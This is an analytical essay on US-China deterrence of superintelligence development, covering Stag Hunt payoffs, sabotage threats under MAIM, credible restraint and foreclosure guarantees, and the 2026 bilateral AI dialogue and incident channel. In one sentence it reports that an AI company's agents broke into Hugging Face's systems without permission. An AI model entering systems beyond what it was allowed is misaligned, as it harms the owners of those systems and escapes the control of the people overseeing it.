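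In an illustrative Stag Hunt, shared restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing is worth 3, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. A state should hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will too. If the threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing to 2, that threshold falls to 50%. A believable threat can therefore make up for some missing trust. But if the threatening state is openly racing, holding back is worth 0 to its rival, so the threat must lower the value of racing below 0 to deter it. That would normally require a punishment beyond the loss of the project.

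Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Even if they are right, the United States would have trouble convincing China that it had chosen restraint. In November 2026, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. If the United States then threatened to sabotage a Chinese recursion, China could easily conclude that the United States wanted to win the race rather than stop it.

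In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest identify two difficulties with an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival:

- The power shift problem is that a cost that restrains the United States today may not restrain it once it is dominant. If a government could gain 1,000 by breaking its promise and would lose 50 in reputation, even an aggressive government would make the promise and break it later.
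- The type shift problem is that intentions can change. A sincere president may leave office, or may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

Ordinary penalties for lying would do little to make the United States keep its promise to a rival. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Other states usually punish a liar in later dealings, but a dominant United States would need their cooperation less. The same difficulties would arise under MAIM if the threatening state promised to spare a rival that complied, then got ahead while the rival held back.

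Patell and Guest think the problem is easier if adversaries are uncertain about what AI can do. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain it if it is possible, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to threaten China's survival. The overall danger is 10%. If American measures lowered the 40% to 10%, the overall danger would fall to 2.5%. If China would attack only when the danger exceeded 5%, an American promise would have prevented a war even though China still had considerable doubts about it.

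For the hardest cases, they propose "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its adversaries' survival even if it wanted to. One option is hardware that would keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. This would not depend on the character of future presidents, but an adversary would have to verify that the hardware worked and that no secret system lacked it. They also want measures that need no technical breakthrough, such as diplomacy and changes to the rules on who in the government may use powerful systems.

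Mazarr's strategy of restraint and resilience, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, would drop the threat of sabotage. The two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI progress, exchange information about their policies, and cooperate on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would also gather better intelligence about the other's progress and keep investing in AI to avoid falling behind.

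This requires less trust than it might seem, because resilience would protect a country even if the other broke its promise. Neither country would have to persuade its rival that it was ready to start a war. But if one side seemed about to gain a permanent lead, which Mazarr considers unlikely, the other would have a strong reason to break its promise, and the leader would have a strong reason to prepare for that.

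### The US-China dialogue since September 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about sabotage. China's commerce ministry said in September that they had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to the announcement carried by ABC News.

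On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying that the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, and Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails".

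TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work or be monitored. Trump did not give details of the guardrails or say when the two countries would negotiate them. It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place separately from the summit. The military agreement concerns the use of AI in war, so a country could comply with it fully while running an intelligence recursion in a civilian laboratory.

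The incident channel may be more useful for deterrence. Triolo thinks one likely use would be to explain that an AI agent had broken into computers in the other country without permission, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI platform Hugging Face in July. If an American agent got into a Chinese data centre by accident, China might mistake this for the kind of limited attack recommended under MAIM. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation if China believed it. But a state could also use the channel to pass off deliberate sabotage as an accident, and that excuse would become more plausible as real accidents became more common.

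The countries have not settled what would trigger a notification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

Neither government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects to prevent superintelligence, though private warnings or classified plans may exist. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report in which Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, discusses what the United States could do if China were about to develop AGI first. The options include cyberattacks, sabotage and, as a last resort, bombing. A Chinese analyst might read this as a hint of official thinking, but Stokes does not speak for the current administration.

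Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, thinks some threats are better left unspoken. When the interviewer in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* asked whether the United States should get bombs ready in case data centres went rogue, he replied that "certain things don't have to be said". Staying silent lets a government avoid committing itself to an attack, and a rival that already fears one may need no reminder. But an unspoken threat will not deter a rival that has never considered the possibility.
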